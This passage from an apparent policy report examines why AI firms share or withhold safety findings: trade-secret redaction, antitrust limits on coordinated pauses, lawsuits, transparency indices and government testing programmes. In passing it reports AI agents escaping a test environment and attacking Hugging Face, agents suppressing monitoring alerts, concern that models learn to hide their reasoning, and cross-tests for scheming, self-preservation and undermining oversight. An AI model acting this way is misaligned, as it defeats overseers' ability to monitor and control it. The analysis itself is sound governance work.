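Hattingh argues that under the bills as they stood in September 2025, a firm could black out whatever it considered necessary to protect its trade secrets, even if what remained made no sense. It had to describe and justify each redaction, but only as far as it could without revealing the secret. No official had to review the result. Even an honest firm could withhold information the public needs to judge a risk, because that information may also be a genuine trade secret.

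SB 53 as enacted has the same weakness, with some limits. Redactions must be necessary, and developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California can also investigate and demand documents, but someone has to suspect a problem first, and a heavily redacted page gives officials little evidence of one.

Firms may seldom need to redact much, though, because they write the frameworks themselves and can describe a test in terms too general to reveal anything secret. Under AB 2013, for example, an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its model Grok on a particular drawing might learn the name of a dataset and when xAI collected it, but, as Popular AI points out, the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. A summary can therefore comply fully without answering the illustrator's question. To fix this, the state would have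 to specify what a useful answer contains. A narrower exception for trade secrets would not help, because the firm has redacted nothing.

Firms could therefore use redaction to comply while revealing little, though it is only one way to do so. Redaction matters most for test procedures, failed experiments and the details of how a safeguard works.

Hattingh proposes two changes. Firms could no longer redact a trade secret that the public needed to be reasonably informed about a catastrophic risk, except for security reasons. They would also send their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the firm's side. Both ideas have precedents. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals make firms justify their secrecy claims and let members of the public petition for a review. Pennsylvania can require the disclosure of some safety information about storage tanks even if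 it is a trade secret.

Hattingh also thinks that states should act early. If they let AI firms redact freely for ten years and then change the rules, the firms can claim, as the tobacco companies did, that the law had led them to expect secrecy. This seems a stronger reason to act soon than the redactions themselves, because without such claims a legislature could restrict redactions whenever they became a problem. A simple precaution would be a sentence in each statute warning that the exception for trade secrets may change.

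### What rivals may not agree to do

A firm that is willing to share still has to worry about antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Both the government and customers can sue, and customers can recover three times their losses.

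Courts would normally judge joint testing or an exchange of alignment methods under the rule of reason, and either would have a good chance of being found lawful. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) is more concerned that legal uncertainty will deter firms. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but only on models they had already released. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain this limit. The wish to keep unreleased models secret could also explain it, and the exercise itself gives no evidence for one explanation over the other.

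The law is much less friendly to an agreement to slow down. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, his longer paper on the subject, Felstead considers a scheme in which all developers would stop work on a type of model once one of them found that it had dangerous abilities. The legal risk depends on how they arrange it:

1. Each firm decides for itself whether to pause. Without an agreement, there is little risk.
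2. The firms sign a contract to pause together. This is very risky, because it looks like an agreement to limit output.
3. Each firm makes a separate contract with the same outside auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one model fails a test. A court might still see a joint restriction on output, although the auditor's independence would give the firms a better argument for the rule of reason.
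4. A law or regulation requires the pause. Firms that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

A publicly overseen programme could therefore solve part of the problem by issuing the instruction itself. American courts also generally protect competitors who lobby together for a new law, so the firms could jointly ask for one. But an official's attendance and approval at a meeting would not be enough, because an agreement that the firms are free to refuse still counts as their own.

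European law is similar. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit technical development. An agreement may still be lawful if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in the market. Many joint research agreements are exempt automatically, but competitors qualify only if their combined market share is at most 25 per cent.

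In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The carmakers were allowed to work together on the cleaning technology. AI firms that jointly developed a safeguard would be doing something much like the carmakers' offence if they also agreed never to offer anything safer, but joint development alone would have little in common with it.

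In September 2026, four subscribers to chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google sued in an American court, and asked to represent subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies made an illegal pact to slow development, which would make their subscriptions less valuable (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Less than a week earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed the same day. In November, the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026).

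The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and several executives praising the same essay may not amount to one. The case also concerns the pace of development, which raises quite different issues from sharing a method for detecting deceptive models. Even so, a cautious company lawyer could cite the case as a reason to cancel a meeting.

### Remedies, and whether anyone has adopted them

Felstead's proposals build on existing law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss if the partners notify the government. A well-designed alignment project could probably use the Act today. The Act does not cover agreements to limit output, so Felstead suggests that Congress add a narrow, temporary exception for pauses linked to a specific danger. Alternatively, Congress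 could copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted sharing information about cyber threats from antitrust law.

Regulators could also act without Congress. In December 2024, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 guidelines on how they would assess collaborations between competitors. They began consulting on a replacement in February 2026, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the update as still in progress in July. The old guidelines included a "safety zone" for partners with a combined market share of no more than 20 per cent. Restoring it might help smaller AI developers, but it would do little for the largest, whose combined share would almost certainly exceed the limit.

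The firms disagree about what antitrust relief they need. Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that the companies could begin without one, and OpenAI's chief lobbyist said it had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that by October AI companies had asked both Congress and the regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

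Officials were unenthusiastic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, thought a request for both regulation and an exemption looked like an attempt by big firms to keep out smaller ones. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, made much the same objection. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law was sufficient and offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern. In 2014 the agencies issued a statement reassuring firms that they could exchange technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this statement as a useful template for safety sharing. It would not necessarily cover agreements about when to release an AI model or how fast to develop one.

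None of the new remedies appears to have been adopted by mid-November 2026. Senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill, Gold reported in September (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). Two months later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking a panel of experts whether firms needed an exemption (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

Firms can already use the Justice Department's business review procedure to describe a planned collaboration and learn whether the department intends to challenge it. Felstead considers this more burdensome than general guidance, and a favourable answer would not stop customers from suing. Still, a firm that blames antitrust law for not sharing its alignment methods, but never submits a plan for review, probably has another reason.

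### When safety findings become evidence

A firm that investigates its own models creates records that its opponents can demand in court. Trade secret status offers limited protection. In California's courts, a firm can refuse to reveal a secret only if refusing would not conceal fraud or cause injustice. A judge will often order the firm to give the material to the people suing it, on condition that they keep it confidential, so rivals and the public may never see it.

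Hiring an outside investigator doesn't necessarily let a firm withhold the findings in a lawsuit. After the American bank Capital One suffered a data breach in 2019, its lawyers commissioned a report from a security company. A federal court made the bank hand the report over to customers who were suing, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons even without the lawsuit. For the same reason, a firm that routinely commissions alignment evaluations would have difficulty withholding them.

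California's suit against OpenAI shows how a firm's findings can be used against it. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit on 16 November 2026 over a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that its testing is a public nuisance.

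Some of his evidence comes from OpenAI. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research report that found more capable models harder to supervise. Alignment researchers would want any developer to publish both findings, but OpenAI's lawyers may now regret that it did, because the findings are being used against it in the lawsuit.

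But withholding information also got OpenAI into trouble. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but admitted to investigators that there had been more than 80. If OpenAI had published all of them, Bonta would have had a weaker case that it misled the public, but perhaps a stronger one that its testing was dangerous.

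The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is true, OpenAI complied narrowly even under direct legal orders, and a voluntary programme could expect less. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer had found.

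California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a tiny sum for OpenAI. The court could reach a far larger total by counting violations differently, for example by counting each misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and wants the court to order changes to its practices, which could cost much more.

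The fear is that firms will respond by investigating less, or by not writing down their conclusions. It is too early to tell whether they will, and a decision not to run an awkward experiment would leave no trace. In the week of the suit, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators, with public reports to follow, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But OpenAI had already promised independent assessments under an accord with the White House, so going ahead shows only that the suit did not make it abandon a public commitment.

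A public programme would worsen this conflict if the government that received the findings could also sue over them. Firms would want it to promise not to use their reports in court. A complete promise would go too far, since a firm could protect itself from the consequences of an accident by reporting it. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives American hospitals a narrower protection. The analyses they prepare for outside safety organisations are generally privileged, but patients' medical records can still be used as evidence. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests but creates no similar privilege, so a court can still order a developer to produce its own copy.

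## What firms publish when nothing compels them

AI firms have published a good deal of safety findings, even though hardly any law required it until recently and the findings can be used against them in court. This record is the best guide to what a voluntary programme could expect from them, although researchers can only count published papers and score the documents they can find.

### What the papers cover

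*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author from one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six leading American universities. It classes 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. These make up about 15 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities'.

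The team searched titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, an open database of research, for terms such as "language model", and added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. It then used a second keyword search to pick out possible safety papers, and an OpenAI language model to help sort them into eight categories. For most comparisons, the team credited each institution for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors.

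The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and testing models, usually before release. This is encouraging for a public alignment programme, because firms already publish on its subject without being told to. They publish much less about what happens once people use the models. Only 67 company papers, or 4 per cent, dealt with risky uses and effects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Six covered behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion, and none of those looked at addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

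Strauss and colleagues think companies avoid these topics because detailed records of use could reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, and so invite lawsuits. This is plausible, but the universities had no products to protect and did little better, with 6 per cent of their papers on the same areas. This may be because the companies hold the data.

The dataset has some large gaps. The team didn't collect papers from Meta's website. The dataset also leaves out the citations for OpenAI's main paper on training models to follow instructions. That paper had about 13,000 citations, compared with 17,709 for all the OpenAI papers in the study combined. The team identified risk areas by keyword, so it could miss a paper on chatbots and self-harm if the abstract used none of the listed words.

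The main problem is that nobody outside a firm knows how much research it did. Better publication data would not solve this, because a result that nobody wrote up does not appear in a database, whatever the reason. Suppose a firm finishes 20 safety projects one year and publishes 10, then finishes 40 the next year and publishes 12. Its publication count rises by a fifth, while the share of projects it publishes falls from 50 to 30 per cent.

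### Promises to the White House

Another approach is to compare firms' promises with the evidence they publish. In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them from what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on 76 per cent of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

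The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13.

Fewer firms scored points on sharing information as the questions became more demanding. All 16 got a point for joining a forum, because they all belonged to a consortium that the US AI Safety Institute had set up. Nine got one for sharing non-public information with other companies, and seven for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to let the institute test their models. A public programme would need firms to share non-public information with the government, which the other 14 could not show they had done.

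Twelve of the 16 firms got the point for advancing safety research, which looks like a better result. But the commitment was vague, and Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard. Even Apple got the point. Because the scoring was yes-or-no, it doesn't distinguish firms that do a little safety research from those that do a lot.

Firms also scored points without giving anything up. The average score for watermarking was 92 per cent, partly because half the firms made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps them sell the models.

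The scoring could also be too harsh, because only one of the eight commitments involved public disclosure. A firm could fulfil the other seven privately and score zero on them. The study also can't show that the commitments changed what firms did, since some might have done the same without them.

### Two indices, firm by firm

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering much more than safety, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their models on the economy. The average score in this third and latest edition, from December 2025, was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024.

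Part of the fall comes from a harder test, since the team replaced many indicators and raised the standard for others. But some firms also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. IBM and Writer improved a good deal even on the harder test, and IBM's 95 was the highest score in any edition. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, puts xAI and the image generator Midjourney last with 14 each.

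Seven experts graded nine firms in six areas for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), using evidence up to 3 June. The experts chose their own weights for the 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Five of the firms also answered the institute's survey. The institute acknowledges that it could not check what firms told it.

The table shows the results side by side. The White House study and the Transparency Index scored Google as a whole, while the Safety Index graded Google DeepMind.

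| Firm | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Transparency Index, December 2025 | Safety Index, overall | Safety Index, information sharing | Safety papers, January 2023 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Down 5 points | C+ | B+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | 83% | Down 14 points | C | B− | 28 |
| Google | 77% | Down 6 points | C | B− | 40 |
| Meta | 67% | Down 29 points | D+ | D+ | 9 |
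| Z.ai | Did not sign | Not scored | D− | D | 0 |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | 26 (first score) | D− | D | 4 |
| xAI | Did not sign | 14 (first score) | F | D | 0 |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | 32 (first score) | F | D− | 0 |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Down 37 points | F | D− | 0 |

The paper counts in the last column come from a list that includes only technical work relevant to extreme risks, so they are far smaller than those of Strauss and colleagues. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, kept the list until July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute then extended it.

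The three firms with the best overall grades published 114 of the 127 papers in the table, and four of the others published none. If the economic model of data sharing carried over to safety, firms that were behind would share more readily than the leaders. These counts don't refute the model, because a firm with hardly any safety researchers has little to share. Testing it would require knowing what each firm had found as well as what it published.

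The information-sharing grades also need careful reading, because five of their ten indicators record whether a firm signed, endorsed or submitted something. One is whether it answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A firm could do well on these without revealing anything about its models. Some of the others measure disclosure, such as whether a firm published the standing instructions it gives its chatbot and the document describing how it wants the model to behave. Anthropic was the only one of the nine firms to publish both.

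By 2026 some of this publishing was not voluntary. The institute noted that firms issued fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The research papers are therefore better evidence of what firms publish by choice.

Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five finished in the middle. The team suggests that big developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to seek a very good one. If so, a public ranking might lead a programme's worst performers to improve, but it would have little effect on the leaders.

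### Decisions to hold back

Firms occasionally announce that they are withholding something, or reporters find out. These cases say more about motives than the scores do.

When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it said it would hide the model's raw reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before it answers, and show customers a summary. It cited the user's experience, its competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces for signs of bad behaviour. A rival could train its own model on published traces. Publication could also make monitoring less reliable, because customers might complain about ugly or alarming traces, and a firm that trained its model to tidy them up could teach it to hide what it was doing.

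OpenAI still used the traces for monitoring in 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, a monitoring system reads all the reasoning of the coding agents that OpenAI's staff use in their standard work. The company also disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models during training, and said it had found no clear evidence of harm. So the monitoring reason still applies, and OpenAI will sometimes publish an awkward finding about the traces. This doesn't establish whether OpenAI still hides the raw traces from customers in late 2026, or whether competition is still one of its reasons.

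Strauss and colleagues cite an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind was slowing its release of research to keep a competitive edge. In their own data, DeepMind's generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Secrecy probably explains only part of this fall, because papers also fell markedly at Microsoft and three of the universities, which had no such policy. DeepMind was also turning from a research laboratory into the maker of Google's Gemini models, which would have left its staff less time to write papers.

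DeepMind still publishes safety papers. The Safety Index lists 13 for 2023, 11 for 2024, 9 for 2025 and 7 for the first five months of 2026. The recovery could mean that the company had delayed papers instead of suppressing them, or that the institute's staff included more papers than Stein-Perlman had. The limits may also have applied mainly to capabilities research. These figures don't show whether the limits remain in force in late 2026.

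Other firms have withheld or delayed documentation without giving a reason. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and Google was so late with its documents for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

Firms can also control what outsiders publish about unreleased models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that results from testing before release were confidential or needed its approval. It also said it had the final say over what went into its system cards, the reports it issues with new models. Outsiders could test a model freely once it was on sale.

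Firms can withdraw voluntary commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the Safety Index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. A programme that relied on firms' promises to publish would run the same risk.

### Which reasons fit the evidence

Firms usually explain their secrecy by competition, misuse, security or lack of time. The data can test some of these better than others.

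The Transparency Index found that firms were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used for training, how people use their models and what effects the models have. The risk of misuse explains little of this secrecy. Knowing a data centre's electricity consumption would probably not help a terrorist. The risk of misuse is a better reason for withholding the details of tests for dangerous abilities.

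Firms have a good security reason to say little about how they protect their model weights, and Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness could help thieves. Ten or eleven of the 16 firms they scored got zero on this commitment (the paper's text and table disagree about Palantir). But for each part of the commitment, at least one firm published enough to meet it, so the others could probably say more without much danger.

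The effort companies put into reporting clearly affects their scores, but it can't explain the large differences in how far those scores fell. Only 30 per cent of the companies that the Transparency Index team contacted in 2025 agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent in 2024, and those that prepared their own scored considerably higher. Yet the team had to write the first draft for both Anthropic and Mistral, and Anthropic lost 5 points while Mistral lost 37. Meta prepared its own report and still lost 29.

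That leaves competition, which is hard to separate from fear of lawsuits. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let anyone download the weights of the models the index scored, yet they averaged only 30 points. They released the models but said little about how they had made them. A list of training data would help rivals compete, but it would also help copyright owners sue, and Anthropic has already paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. Either motive could explain the silence, but a public programme that promised confidentiality would remove only the fear of rivals.

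## How firms have responded to public programmes and to joint work

The UK already has something close to a publicly overseen alignment programme. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund alignment research anywhere in the world. Several frontier developers contribute to it. Their contributions show what firms will give when a government wants help with research but doesn't ask to inspect the firms.

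### Paying for other people's research

The fund began with just over £15 million. By February 2026 it had more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and was backing 60 projects in eight countries, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published by the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also support the fund, as do public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia and several philanthropies and investors. Google isn't among the backers DSIT lists, although a Google DeepMind researcher sits on the project's advisory board.

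The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Institute staff judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, original and useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver it. They shortlisted 101 and spent a few weeks helping those applicants improve their plans. A separate panel then assessed the full proposals so that staff didn't judge work they had helped improve.

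The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lets each funder score applications by its own criteria, so a developer could in principle favour research that suits its business. OpenAI apparently didn't use this power. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes its grant as paying for more of the projects that the institute had already vetted, with no influence on how the institute selected them.

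Recipients of Alignment Project funding must send the UK AI Security Institute a final report, but no general rule requires them to publish. The institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states that any limits on publication would depend on the project and its funder. Universities and charities typically get grants. Companies may instead get money from venture capital investors, who may want to keep commercially sensitive results private.

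The government has kept some power to publish the work it funds. Under DSIT's standard grant agreement, the recipient owns whatever it creates, but the department gets a permanent, free, worldwide licence to use the material in support of other projects, including by publishing or selling it.

A university can probably accept these terms, but a frontier developer would struggle to. The licence covers all material that the recipient produces during the funding period, including know-how. Another clause lets the recipient keep ownership of its unrelated work but doesn't clearly exclude that work from the licence. The agreement also gives the department the final say on whether freedom of information law exempts a document from release. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, these terms are not negotiable for projects that the department funds. They were presumably never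 meant for a company with a secret training method, and a programme would need a different contract to have such companies do the research.

The firms gave money and computing power. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the total, Amazon supplies cloud computing, and grant holders can get credits for using AI models over the internet. The institute and its partners mention no unreleased models, training data or internal methods among the contributions. The project doesn't appear to have asked for these, so this doesn't mean that firms refused.

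OpenAI argues that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs the newest models and a great deal of computing power, and that outsiders are more useful for exploratory and theoretical work. The projects the institute selected in February mostly fit this description. For example, economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and physicists and neuroscientists at Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable.

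The division is convenient for OpenAI because outsiders can do that kind of work without learning its secrets. It is also partly sensible, since a theorist doesn't need OpenAI's source code. But it leaves OpenAI as the only judge of its newest models, and researchers who can use only the models already on sale won't see any alignment problem that first appears in the newer ones.

DSIT announced in February that a second round would open in the summer. By August, the UK AI Security Institute said in *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. Firms may have been unwilling to pay again, but the institute may equally have had other priorities or too few staff to supervise another 60 projects.

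### Lending models to government testers

Testing agreements have given governments more direct access to AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US government in August 2024. The Trump administration later renamed the testing body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and renegotiated both agreements to reflect its own priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements in May 2026.

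By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. This makes the tests far more informative, because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out, and testers who see only the refusal can't tell how much damage it could do if somebody got around its training. Supplying such a model is also a real concession by the firm, because a thief would find it much more useful than the version on sale.

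The agreements are mainly about national security, so they cover only part of what an alignment programme would need. Testers look for abilities that would help with cyberattacks or military misuse, which a model can have while still doing exactly what its developer intends. Microsoft's agreement seems to come closest to alignment work. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that Microsoft will work with government scientists to probe "unexpected behaviours" and develop shared datasets and testing procedures. Microsoft has a similar agreement with the British institute.

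xAI's signature is the most interesting, because the company was fighting California's training-data law in court at the time. It was apparently willing to let federal officials test its models before release, but not to tell its competitors where its data came from. This is what one would expect from a firm that is more worried about rivals than about the state.

The explanation may be more commercial. A week before the May agreements, the Pentagon announced deals with seven AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks. A firm that wants government contracts has good reason to help government testers, and it might be less cooperative with a public alignment programme that has no contracts to award.

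The public learns very little from this testing. NIST's announcement gives the number of evaluations but none of the results. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), but a month later it still had not released the text (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The testing centre has since changed its name again, to CAISSI. According to HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, it has stopped publishing its regular assessments and its staff now report informally to a White House office. HeadTopics is an aggregator that rewrites other outlets' stories, so this is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the other examples.

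One of the centre's partners, Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, has published results from their joint work. The two developed a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for either harmless or dangerous purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tried the questions on about 30 frontier models. The best model got roughly 67 per cent right, and most models still answered when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale published the results but withheld the questions so that developers couldn't train their models on them. Other government tests could be reported in the same way without revealing how any model was built, so it is hard to blame the centre's silence about the rest on trade secrets alone.

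### When a government wants the model held back

Since soon after its creation in 2023, the British institute has tested leading developers' models before release. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. An American official told Politico that the purpose was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that the request was reasonable "because they're American companies".

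Anthropic appears to have gone along with this. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the company did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model and announced that it was working with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad. Anthropic was in a weak position to object, since earlier in the year Washington had reportedly blocked it from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

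On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its request and that developers could again give the British early access. The Straits Times carried the news from Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters had not yet received a response from the White House or either company.

Even a few weeks of this is a problem for any programme that depends on foreign firms. Britain could write excellent confidentiality rules, win every developer's trust, and still lose access because of a US government decision. A firm that didn't want to be tested could also use such a decision as a respectable excuse. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was looking for one, but outsiders will struggle to tell a firm's reluctance from its government's.

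### Europe's code of practice

The European Union instead attached a voluntary code of practice to a law, the AI Act. The Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the code, published in July 2025, sets out an accepted way of meeting them. The code's chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most capable models. A firm that doesn't sign the code must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

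Most of the leading Western developers signed that summer, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google was visibly reluctant. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that requirements that exposed trade secrets could slow AI development in Europe.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, objected that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond what the Act required. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that the rest of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright chapter was an overreach.

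The safety chapter is in some ways the most intrusive of the three. Firms that sign it agree to send the Commission's AI Office an account of how they manage severe risks and a report on each model the chapter covers, and to report serious incidents. But they send most of this in confidence, and can remove commercially sensitive material from any summary they publish. The other chapters cover model documentation and copyright, which are closer to what xAI was trying to keep secret in California. xAI's decision to sign only the safety chapter therefore looks less erratic than it did at the time, since the rules it resisted were the ones about its data.

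The reasons that firms gave may not be the full explanation. Meta cited "legal uncertainty", but it also had a lot to lose from disclosing its training data because copyright owners were already suing it, and legal uncertainty was a more respectable objection to give. Still, the Act applied to signatories and non-signatories alike, so Meta was at most refusing one method of compliance.

### Rivals test each other's models

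In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to test each other's models, and they published the results on the same day in August. The design was clever because neither firm had to disclose much. Each ran its in-house tests without handing them over, and neither had to explain how it had built the models being tested. Both firms turned off some of the external safeguards normally placed around their models, which gave the testers more access than an ordinary customer would get.

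Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini), and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* Anthropic looked for flattery, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine oversight. OpenAI looked at whether the Claude models obeyed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, whether users could trick them into breaking their rules, how often they made things up, and whether they schemed.

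Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, found that in these simulated settings OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, were at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's models. OpenAI's ordinary chat models did worse. GPT-4.1, for example, was easier to misuse (VentureBeat, *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*). The Claude models handled conflicting instructions well and often declined to answer when they might have been wrong, which reduces false answers but also makes a model less useful.

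Anthropic published a result favourable to its main competitor, and OpenAI allowed the publication of weaknesses in products it was selling. Both seem to have taken part in good faith. The findings are also more useful than a firm's tests of its own models, because a rival has no reason to test those models leniently.

Because the tests covered only released models, the findings dated quickly. OpenAI (2025) noted that it had launched GPT-5 since the tests, so the findings described models it had begun to replace. Apart from any worry about competition law, Anthropic probably had another reason not to share unreleased models with OpenAI. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools in the month the results appeared, because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly used Claude while building new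 GPT models.

The exercise also took a lot of effort. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* reports that Anthropic welcomed the precedent but expected such closely coordinated work to remain a small part of its safety testing. A public body could reduce the effort by scheduling the tests, supplying computing power and settling disputes about the findings. It could also hold an unreleased model on its own computers and run the rival's tests there, so that neither firm obtained the other's property.

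### The Frontier Model Forum and the autumn talks

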